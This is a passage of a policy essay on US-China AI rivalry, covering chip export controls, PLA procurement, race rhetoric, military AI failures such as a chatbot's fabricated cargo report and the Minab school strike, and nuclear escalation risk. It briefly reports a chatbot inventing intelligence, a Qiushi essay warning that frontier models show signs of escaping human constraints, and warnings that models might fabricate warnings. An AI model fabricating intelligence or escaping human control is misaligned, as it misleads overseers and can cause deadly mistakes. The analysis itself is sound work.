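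The $54.6 billion figure is therefore good evidence of what the administration wants, but a Chinese planner who used it to estimate what the United States is building would greatly overestimate the American programme. Even so, the House's $1 billion is more than four times what the group had in 2026, and a cautious rival may plan for the full request.

### How the chip controls work

The United States also competes by trying to slow China's progress. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began restricting China's access to advanced chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. It said it aimed to limit China's ability to buy or make chips critical for military advantage. In December 2024 it extended the rules to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, as well as to more chip-making tools and more products made outside the United States,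 according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

BIS controls exports by listing products according to their technical performance and requiring a licence to send them to certain places or customers. Before November 2026, sellers needed a licence to ship advanced AI chips to about 40 countries and to any company headquartered in China, wherever it operated. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains how the new rule goes further. Previously, a data centre in Malaysia could buy American chips and rent them to a Chinese laboratory, which could use them to train a model even though the chips never entered China and no Chinese company owned them.

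Since 19 November 2026 a supplier has needed a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,980 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which gives it about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts it at 750. Developers have trained frontier models on clusters of more than 100,000 chips, so the limit is far below what a Chinese laboratory would need to compete at the frontier.

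The rule also applies to chips already installed. A data centre in another country needs authorisation if it starts renting them to a Chinese company above the threshold, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence. Exporters must check who owns the data centre's customers. If the data centre refuses to provide this information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of the forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

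Shipping chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also requires a licence, because the US government thinks chips sent there are more likely to reach unauthorised users. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

Some gaps remain. The threshold counts chips in one data centre or in several linked ones, so a Chinese company might stay under it by renting smaller amounts from unconnected operators. This would make it harder to train a large model, which needs thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, but would be less of a problem for answering users' questions. The rule also does not address distillation, and it removed a control on exporting the weights of advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The government had never enforced that control, which was part of a wider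 Biden administration rule.

The United States has loosened its chip export controls as well as tightened them. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue, which suggests that he sees access to chips partly as something to trade. Chinese laboratories have to plan for further changes in either direction, so they have good reason to want Chinese chips even when American ones are on sale.

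### China as an argument against rules at home

Fear of China also affects the rules American companies face at home. In 2025 supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws argued that a patchwork of rules would slow the United States in its contest with China. The Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1. That December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and said the country was in a race with its adversaries.

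Trump became more open to safeguards in autumn 2026, but his condition stayed the same. In early November Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Later that month, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". The Pentagon's top AI officer had applied the same argument to military AI in September, when he answered calls for a slowdown by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", according to Graham.

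The argument has some force against rules that would stop American companies from training better models while Chinese companies carried on. If the lead is three to ten months, a one-year halt would erase it. The argument is much weaker against rules that cause little delay. Suppose the government required a month of testing before each release, and developers kept working on the next model during the tests. Each release would come a month later, but the delays would not add up. The American lead in released models would shrink by one month in total, and the lead in unreleased models would stay the same. A requirement to report dangerous incidents would delay releases even less.

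Competition with China can also be a reason for more rules. The administration imposed the November chip rule because of China, even though it puts heavy burdens on American companies, which have to investigate their customers' customers. Better security at AI laboratories would also be a burden, but it would make American models harder to steal. It is reasonable to ask whether a rule would help China, but the answer depends on what the rule does.

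### "Intelligentized" warfare

Chinese strategists divide military modernisation into three overlapping stages. Mechanisation gave armies engines and heavy weapons, and "informatisation" connected them through sensors and networks. The third stage, "intelligentisation", adds AI throughout the force, in drones, logistics, intelligence and command. In its 2019 defence white paper, China said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon" and accused the United States of provoking competition among major powers. American officials make roughly the same accusation against China.

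The People's Liberation Army (PLA) treats war as a contest between systems, in which a side wins by disabling the connections that let its opponent see, decide and act together. AI would help by finding the few radars, data links or headquarters whose loss would do the most damage, and matching available weapons to them. The Pentagon's reports call one version of this idea "multi-domain precision warfare". Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the PLA, drew attention in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) to Chinese writers who expected combat to become too fast for human minds to follow.

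Some of the PLA's reasons for wanting AI have little to do with American AI. Its publications have long described some officers as unable to judge a situation, understand their orders or cope with surprises. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so few of its commanders have experienced one. Software that proposes plans and simulations that let officers practise could partly make up for these weaknesses, but both may be hard to build without combat data. Hegseth's strategy lists two decades of such data among the American advantages that no other military can copy.

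In October 2025, the Chinese Communist Party's leadership adopted recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan that call for faster development of unmanned and intelligent forces and of defences against them. On the civilian side, they promote "AI+", a policy of spreading AI through industry, science, public services and daily life. The government had already set targets for this policy in August 2025, calling for new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. None of these targets for using AI requires China to have the best model in the world.

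The Party also wants "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other technologies that China has to import. The state has funded this work for years, and the third round of its national chip fund, which opened in 2024, has capital of 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. Chinese regulators have also discouraged companies from buying some of the Nvidia chips that Washington allows them to have. That makes sense only if Beijing cares more about being independent in a few years than about having as much compute as possible now. This counts against the view that China is racing to build superintelligence, though a government that expected Washington to cut off supplies anyway might do the same.

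### What the PLA is buying

Purchasing records show China's military strategy more concretely than doctrine does. For *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined more than 66,000 PLA procurement records from 2020 and found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment. The purchases included autonomous vehicles, tools for analysing intelligence, and software that predicts when equipment will need repair. The researchers estimated that the PLA spent at least $1.6 billion a year on AI, about as much as the American armed forces did at the time.

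A later CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), found 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. The two studies used different samples, so the eightfold difference between their totals does not measure growth. State-owned defence companies and research institutes were still the leading suppliers in the later study, but private firms and universities had won a large share of the work. The PLA, like the Pentagon, now depends partly on companies outside the traditional arms industry.

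The PLA has also started using general-purpose models. Reuters reported in October 2025 that a dozen PLA tenders that year mentioned DeepSeek, and that the state arms maker Norinco had shown a DeepSeek-powered military vehicle that could drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Researchers at a university in Xi'an wrote that their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners, but this comparison doesn't measure the quality of the assessments.

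Public tenders leave out the most secret purchases, and they are better evidence of what an army wants than of what it has. Chinese experts are often less impressed by China's military AI than foreign experts are. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of CSET read 64 articles by Chinese defence specialists and found widespread worry about poor data, vulnerable networks and inadequate testing. Many of the specialists doubted that the PLA was ready for the kind of war its doctrine describes.

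The Pentagon's December 2025 report on China's military says the PLA wants to use AI for unmanned systems, intelligence analysis, decision support, cyber operations and information campaigns, among other things. It also concludes that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. The Pentagon has a reason to emphasise Chinese strength because it asks Congress for money to meet this threat, but its list of AI uses largely matches what outside researchers found in the tenders. Both sources describe a military trying to apply AI to ordinary military problems. A secret programme to build superintelligence would probably leave different traces, such as huge purchases of computing power, and might leave none in public.

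### What Beijing says about the race

Chinese diplomats oppose an AI arms race. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, the government objected to using the technology to seek absolute military advantage. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, the premier, Li Qiang, warned against letting AI become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and proposed an international organisation for AI cooperation.

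A state can want AI weapons for itself and still prefer a world in which neither side has many of them, so the PLA's tenders do not show that China's position is hypocritical. These two preferences make up the prisoner's dilemma. But China gives up little by taking this position. As the weaker competitor, it gains from a norm against seeking dominance, and it has not offered to reduce any programme of its own.

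China does not support slowing AI development in general either. Its leaders speak of giving development and safety equal weight, and its AI+ initiative depends on better and cheaper models. They also have reason to be suspicious of a limit on frontier AI. It would preserve the current ranking of countries, with the United States first, and the US government, which is the most able to propose such a limit, is also trying to cut off China's supply of chips.

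A surprising essay appeared in November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's journal of theory. It warned that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

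China could have several motives for printing the *Qiushi* essay, which is not itself a policy. Warning about loss of control makes China look responsible and puts pressure on the United States, which has the strongest models. But the journal's main readers are Party officials, and there would be little point in alarming them just to embarrass Washington. The essay is modest evidence that influential people in Beijing are concerned about loss of control. The evidence would be stronger if the Chinese government began to restrict its own laboratories' most capable models for that reason.

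### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Rendall and colleagues are probably right that China is not yet racing to superintelligence. The government's published targets are about adopting AI. Chinese laboratories have publicly released the weights of many of their best models, which the leadership would be unlikely to allow if it thought a small lead in frontier AI could decide the balance of power. Chinese developers also spend far less on compute than American ones.

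Each of these facts has another explanation. Low spending may result from the chip controls rather than modest ambitions. Giving away models is a good strategy for a company that is behind, because it attracts users and makes the leader's product harder to sell. The company can stop when it catches up. Published targets would not mention a secret programme.

Some Chinese companies are also open about aiming higher. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said the company's goal is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further, naming superintelligence as the ultimate goal and promising to add to a 380-billion-yuan investment plan. Wu was talking to customers and investors, as American executives are when they make similar promises.

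The evidence best fits a government that mainly wants to apply AI, alongside several companies that want to build the most powerful AI they can. It does not show a national project to reach superintelligence first. This judgement could quickly become out of date, because the companies are already building much of what such a project would need. The clearest signs of a change would be the state pooling scarce chips from many companies in one programme, or ordering the best laboratories to stop publishing their models.

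American policy can also affect China's strategy. If Chinese leaders read in Pentagon documents that military AI is a race in which speed wins, they may decide that a policy built around adoption is too relaxed, though the abilities of frontier models might persuade them of that anyway. The essay in *Qiushi* does not show whether they will favor limits or racing. Officials who believe AI could threaten human survival have reason both to want limits and to fear being second.

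### Who benefits from talk of a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the popular story of two countries racing to superintelligence goes beyond the evidence about China. He warns that the story could also become self-fulfilling if it persuades each government that the other is already committed to the race.

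Technology companies have helped to spread the idea of a race with China. In 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws and broad rights to train its models on copyrighted work. It warned that the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers had free access to data and American ones did not. Anthropic's case for tighter chip controls also relies on the race with China. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued that the controls were a mistake and that America would lead by having the whole world, including China, build on American chips. In November 2025 he told the *Financial Times* that China was going to win the AI race.

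Three companies used the same race to argue for different policies, and each preferred the one that suited its business. Anthropic, for example, can be right about chip controls even though it would profit from them. But because of these interests, a company's claims about how close China is, or how much a lead would be worth, need support from people with less at stake, such as the government testers and independent researchers who measure the gap.

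Defence companies have similar interests. Palmer Luckey, a co-founder of the drone maker Anduril, and Elon Musk will help direct Project Meridian, a new Pentagon effort to identify the technologies that the armed forces will need, according to Vincent. Their companies could sell some of those technologies. Hegseth presumably wanted the two men because they know a great deal about the subject, but they are unlikely to conclude that the Pentagon should buy less.

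The military competition would exist without any of this lobbying. Project Maven began in 2017, and Chinese strategists were writing about intelligentized warfare at about the same time, years before ChatGPT gave companies a popular product to defend. The PLA's tenders are for real equipment, and a war over Taiwan would be dangerous whether or not superintelligence is possible. This is strong evidence that companies did not invent the rivalry, but it does not show that the two countries are racing to superintelligence. An army can buy thousands of drones and a planning tool based on DeepSeek without anyone in its government believing that the first country to build superintelligence will rule the world.

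## What does rapid military automation cost in safety?

Military software far short of superintelligence could start a fight between the United States and China. In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a chatbot's mistake, according to four anonymous sources cited by CNN that September (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

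An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report and circulated it, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. Armed troops got ready to board, and military aircraft took off. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it and called off the boarding.

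CNN could not establish what the ship was actually carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The Pentagon did not answer its questions. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* points out that it is also unclear whether the analyst suspected an error and what checks the report had passed before it reached the boarding force. Accounts also differ on who caught the mistake. The Indian Express credits more experienced analysts, while others mention only officials. The difference matters because a routine review would probably catch the next mistake too, while a single suspicious officer might not be on duty when it happens.

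One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war", which may be too strong. A similar mistake in 1993, made without chatbots, led to no fighting. The United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none, and the affair left lasting resentment in China. But diplomats argued over the Yinhe for weeks, whereas in 2026 the troops were preparing an armed boarding in the middle of a war, and a single shot could have made the mistake much harder to undo.

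The analyst's own check was the first safeguard to fail, since the evidence behind the chatbot's answer was available. The report format then made the error harder to see, because officers know to be wary of a chatbot's answer but expect a standard intelligence report to contain claims that an analyst has weighed against the sources. The second use of AI therefore did harm even if it added no new errors. US officials told CNN that no single set of rules governs how staff must verify AI-generated information before anyone acts on it. Checking the underlying evidence finally exposed the error, and doing so would have been just as easy before the aircraft took off.

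### Why people believe the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's output instead of looking for other evidence, or even when other evidence contradicts it. It leads people to miss problems the computer did not flag, and to follow its bad advice when they could have found out it was wrong.

Kathleen Mosier and colleagues found both in a 1998 study of 25 airline pilots in a flight simulator. When the automatic equipment failed to carry out an instruction, such as a change of altitude, the pilots missed the failure about 55% of the time. The simulator also displayed a false message that an engine was on fire, while the other instruments showed nothing wrong. The pilots shut the engine down, although they had said that such a message alone would not prove a fire. Many later remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared. The pilots were civilians, but they were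 experienced in a job where mistakes kill people, so experience evidently does not remove the bias.

A heavy workload makes checking the software's proposals even harder. In 2007 Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain published an experiment in which 42 US Navy personnel supervised eight, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirected them to new targets. With 16 missiles, their performance and their awareness of the situation were significantly worse. The experiment measured how much one person can supervise rather than automation bias, but an operator with too much to watch can do little except accept what the software proposes.

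In a study published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, sometimes with advice from an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew a lot. The participants were members of the public, but the finding is worrying for a department that has given more than a million people access to chatbots in a few months. Several of CNN's sources thought younger analysts were especially likely to trust AI without enough scrutiny, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*.

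Haste makes all of this worse by cutting testing short. Suppose a system makes a dangerous error once in every 1,000 uses. A test of 100 uses would have about a 90% chance of missing the error, and it would take about 3,000 uses to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the test missed it, an army that uses the system thousands of times a week would discover it in the field. A test of 3,000 uses would be hard to finish within the January strategy's 30-day deadline for new models if an expert had to judge each answer.

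A long test can also mislead if it takes place in the wrong conditions. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports that Maven, the Pentagon's main targeting software, correctly identified objects roughly 60% of the time. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that human analysts managed 84% and that Maven's score fell below 30% in snow. The software has probably improved since then, but a drop like this is typical of machine learning, which works best on data similar to its training data. An enemy will also try to create unfamiliar conditions with decoys and camouflage.

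### The Patriot shootdowns

The US Army had run into most of these problems by 2003. Its Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and can fire at them automatically. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado in March, killing both crew members, and an American F/A-18 in April, killing the pilot. Both times the system had misclassified the aircraft as a missile.

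British investigators found several causes for the loss of the Tornado. Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radar missiles were so broad that an aircraft returning to base could meet them. The Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed. The battery lacked some of its communications equipment, so its crew could not check what they saw against the wider air picture. The crew reacted quickly and trusted the system, as the Army had trained them to do.

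A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, noted in a 2005 summary that the coalition had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot had engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Suppose that each sortie passed one battery and that the system mistook one friendly aircraft in 10,000 for a missile. It would raise about four false alarms alongside nine correct warnings. An operator who knows that the system correctly identifies 99.99% of friendly aircraft is unlikely to guess that nearly a third of its missile warnings would be wrong.

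The board thought the Patriot system was too automatic and recommended giving operators more control. But it also judged Patriot a success against missiles, and the Army kept it. A crew that did everything by hand might have fired too late at an incoming ballistic missile.

### Maven and the school in Minab

Project Maven has grown into the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It combines more than 150 sources of data, including satellite images, radar signals and intercepted communications. Commanders can use it to list and rank targets, choose which unit should attack and with what weapon, and produce a new list after reviewing the damage. Anthropic's Claude became part of the system in late 2024, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

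The White House says American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran war, or about 340 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that AI helped leaders make smarter decisions "faster than the enemy can react". But a faster campaign can do more harm even if each decision becomes more reliable. For example, an older process with a 2% error rate would produce 80 mistaken strikes across 4,000 targets, while a new one with a 1% error rate would produce 130 across 13,000.

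On 28 February, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, though some estimates of the total are closer to 200. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Walls had separated it from the base since about 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings.

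Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that it found the United States responsible for the strike that destroyed an Iranian school, and that a series of preventable failures had led to it (*Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the official targeting database. Staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years without correcting its entry (*U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, citing *The New York Times*, reported that targeting officials then used a seven-year-old satellite image that did not show the school.

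Hegseth had also removed most of the people whose job was to catch such errors. The Pentagon began a programme to reduce civilian deaths in 2022 and ended it in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). Central Command, which ran the war, had cut its own team from ten people to one, and nobody from any such team reviewed the Minab site. The first day's list had more than 1,000 targets. Working 12 hours a day for a week, one person could have spent about five minutes on each target, and ten people could have spent nearly an hour. Even a careful review might have missed the school, but a reviewer with an hour could have looked for a recent photograph.

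United Nations investigators went further than the Pentagon officials and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. They said the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and Trump has said it may never be possible to determine who was at fault. Advisers to Hegseth planned to hold the Pentagon's report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The report had apparently not come out by early December.

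There is less agreement about AI's part. People made the wrong entry in the database, and officials told *The New York Times* in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Nothing published so far suggests that software decided to attack a school. But Maven received the site with its old label and included it among the recommended targets for the first day. Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff at Central Command also expected it to flag outdated information, and Bloomberg could not find out why. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

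Palantir's account of its software is compatible with the investigators' conclusion that staff relied on it too much. Maven worked as designed, but some users thought it was also checking the intelligence. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that looks for inconsistencies and for reasons to disqualify a target, and a person familiar with the work said it had already caught some. Central Command might have hit the school even without Maven, since several human reviews had missed the error over the years. Maven probably contributed by leaving people less time for each target and giving them the false impression that something else was checking the intelligence.

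### What the Pentagon's rules leave out

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 version requires the weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is looser than requiring a person to approve each attack. A commander could exercise judgement by choosing the area, time and type of target, and then let the weapon find and strike targets on its own.

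Under the directive, developers must test an autonomous weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must stay within the limits of time and place that its commander sets, and if it cannot, it must stop or prompt its operator for further instructions. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces receive them. Certain defensive systems that work under human supervision, such as those that protect ships and bases from sudden or overwhelming attack, do not need this approval. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

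None of this would have required a senior review of the software behind either error of 2026. A Tomahawk flies to a target that people have chosen, and Maven recommends targets without firing anything. The chatbot in the ship case was even less like a weapon. The law of war still applies to every strike, and the people planning one must do everything feasible to verify the target, but that duty does not require anyone to test the software in advance.

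Rules the Biden administration issued in 2024 might have filled part of the gap. The framework accompanying National Security Memorandum 25 told agencies to assess the risks of their most consequential AI uses and train the staff involved. The Trump administration revoked the memorandum. Three Democratic senators criticised the revocation in September 2026 when they asked for independent investigations of the ship and Minab cases, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. One of CNN's sources said there was no real guidance on how keeping a person in the decision would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly troops.

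The Pentagon could extend the directive's senior review to decision-support systems. It would be more practical to cover only software that nominates or ranks targets and AI-generated claims that could lead directly to the use of force, because a broad definition would include every map and spreadsheet that a headquarters uses. Under the narrower rule, a program that schedules truck repairs would be exempt, but Maven would need a review, and the chatbot's claim about the cargo would have needed a check against the original evidence.

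### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026, in the best-known American dispute over limits on military AI, Anthropic refused Hegseth's demand to drop two restrictions from its contract. They barred the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it normally reserves for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. The label let the government stop its contractors from using Claude on government work.

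Anthropic argued that its models were not yet reliable enough to control weapons without human oversight. The Pentagon's strongest argument was that a private company should not decide what a democracy's armed forces may lawfully do, especially during a war. A commander who has built a plan around a model also needs it to be reliable, in the sense that it will not refuse an order halfway through. This concern would remain even if Anthropic's restrictions were wise.

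The Pentagon had made the designation under two laws, and the courts ruled differently on each. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck one down as unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic could influence the model's behaviour because it had trained the model and could in theory send updates to it. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude once it was in use.

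Almost any company that trains and updates a model has the same kind of influence, so by this reasoning the government could call many of its other suppliers risks too. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Since 2018, the full court has overturned three major rulings that favoured the executive, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it will probably agree to rehear this one. It had apparently not decided by early December, so the designation was still in force.

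The Pentagon and Anthropic describe the restrictions differently. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in November that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with Claude's use in Maven, a battlefield management system. American forces kept using Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

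Anthropic's two restrictions would not have prevented the mistakes of 2026. People approved the strike on Minab and ordered the boarding of the ship, so neither case involved a fully autonomous weapon. The legal dispute may still affect safety by showing other suppliers how much business they could lose by refusing the Pentagon. Anthropic says the exclusion has lost it billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A company that finds a fault in its own product now has more reason to keep quiet about it, although selling the armed forces a system that fails would also hurt its business.

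### When speed is worth the risk

Some military tasks require faster reactions than people can manage. A missile that skims the sea at 900 metres a second and appears over the horizon 30 kilometres away will hit a ship in about 33 seconds. Navies have used automatic defences against such missiles for decades. A swarm of drones poses a similar problem, because an operator who needs ten seconds for each drone cannot deal with 50 that arrive within a minute. If jamming cuts the link to the operator, the only defence left may be one that can act without the operator.

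Iran's attacks on American bases at the start of the Iran war were, by the Army's account, the heaviest air attacks on US forces since the Second World War. The defenders intercepted most of them, but one drone reached a command post in Kuwait undetected and killed six soldiers, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. Better automatic detection might have saved them, as might sturdier walls, since survivors said the post was not fortified against drones.

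Attackers can have good reasons to hurry too. A mobile missile launcher may fire and leave within minutes, and destroying it quickly can save the people its next missile would kill. AI might also make attacks more accurate. Software can compare every building on a target list with the latest satellite images, which no human team could do for 1,000 targets in a day. If the feature that Palantir added after Minab works well, it could protect civilians better than the tired staff who did the job before.

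But the two failures of 2026 happened where there was little need for speed. The school at Minab could not move and had been in the database for years. Staff could have checked the fixed sites on the target list well before the order to attack. The usual defence of haste there is that the United States wanted to strike many targets at once, before Iran's forces could respond, but that explains why the list was long, not why checks of fixed sites had to be rushed. A cargo ship travels at perhaps 15 knots, so it would have gone about 55 kilometres further during a two-hour check of the manifest.

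How much checking makes sense depends on how much harm a delay or a mistake could do. If a missile is half a minute from a crowded ship, a delay could kill everyone aboard. A false alarm might waste an interceptor if the sky is otherwise empty, but it may kill a pilot if friendly aircraft are nearby, as they were in 2003. In a dispute with a nuclear-armed state, a mistake could do far more harm than almost any delay.

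Safety failures often make a military less effective too. Patriot's errors killed allied airmen and made pilots afraid of their own side's defences. At Minab the United States fired two expensive missiles at a target of no military value and gave its enemies material for years of propaganda. Boarding the Chinese ship would have caused a crisis with Beijing and turned up no weapons. A military has selfish reasons to avoid such failures, even if it cares nothing about the people they harm.

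Safety and effectiveness conflict when errors harm people other than the user. Checking every target more slowly may spare foreign civilians but put a commander's own soldiers at greater risk, and commanders differ in how they weigh the two. Safety and effectiveness also conflict when a gamble will probably help one side but could draw both into a larger war.

The armed forces may underrate caution even where it would serve them. Commanders can count the targets they hit on the same day, but their mistakes may take months to come out. The public heard about the Chinese ship only because people talked to CNN, and one source said that AI had produced other false intelligence. Because of the pressure to keep up with China, an officer who delays a system can expect blame at once, while one who approves it too early may never hear of the consequences. But the Pentagon could immediately require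 American analysts to show which claims in a report came from a chatbot. This would give China no advantage, so the Pentagon could do it without waiting for Beijing to adopt the same rule.

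## Could AI turn a crisis into a war?

Officials caught the false report about the Chinese ship because they had time to reread it. They might have much less time in a nuclear crisis. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and China, and one fired from a submarine near the coast may take 10 to 15. Once the armed forces have detected a launch and briefed the president, the president may have only a few minutes to decide.

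Faster military automation could shorten this time further, but AI could also lengthen it. If software cuts the analysis of a warning from eight minutes to two, a leader gains six minutes to call the other capital or wait for radar to confirm the launch. The gain disappears if the rival uses AI to attack faster, or if commanders respond sooner because the analysis is done sooner. Jacobs reports in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* that Tong Zhao of Princeton University expects planners to have stronger incentives to rely on AI when they are extremely short of time.

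### Machines that answer each other

In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon let software set their prices for the same genetics book. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other seller's, and the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first seller's. Either rule would have been harmless alone, but together they raised both prices by about 27% each round, and the book reached $23.7 million before anyone stepped in.

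Suppose two navies each have software that raises readiness one step above the level it detects on the other side. A routine exercise could take both to the highest level within minutes, and each navy's records would show that it had only responded. James Johnson, a security researcher at the University of Aberdeen, similarly warned Jacobs that AI agents could amplify each other's reactions.

Pausing trading is a partial remedy in stock markets. During the American "flash crash" of May 2010, a futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds and prices began to recover. Rival militaries have no equivalent authority that can stop them both, but each could require a person to approve every rise in readiness. The delay would do little harm in most cases, but it would be riskier in missile defence and cyber defence, where seconds can matter and automatic reactions are therefore most likely.

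### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He told them it was a false alarm, and later said this was a gut decision with roughly even odds. Petrov thought a real American attack would involve hundreds of missiles, and he distrusted the satellite system, which was new. Investigators concluded that the system had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

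A wrong report from Petrov would have given Soviet leaders an officer's confirmation of an attack when they had only minutes to respond. It would not have started a war on its own, because he could not launch anything himself.

The computer had rated its warning as highly reliable. Petrov's best reason for doubting it was that an American attack with five missiles would achieve little, a judgment the satellite data alone couldn't supply. Software might be able to reason this way too, but developers have no data from a real nuclear missile attack, so they have to train and test warning systems on simulated ones. A system could do very well in those tests and still fail when sunlight strikes at an unusual angle.

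A modern system that compared satellite images with radar and weather data might also have recognised the clouds. This is a good reason to use AI as an additional check, but a weaker reason to let it merge the data from every sensor into one summary, because an officer who sees only the summary cannot notice when the radar disagrees with the satellites.

### Influence without a finger on the button

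Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI can still influence those decisions by classifying a suspected launch, summarising what the enemy seems to intend, drafting a leader's options and managing the network that carries the order. The defence website War on the Rocks notes that AI advice could favour more escalatory options and that a model might invent the intelligence behind a warning. Even when a president makes the final choice among plans drafted by software, someone should know which plans the software left out.

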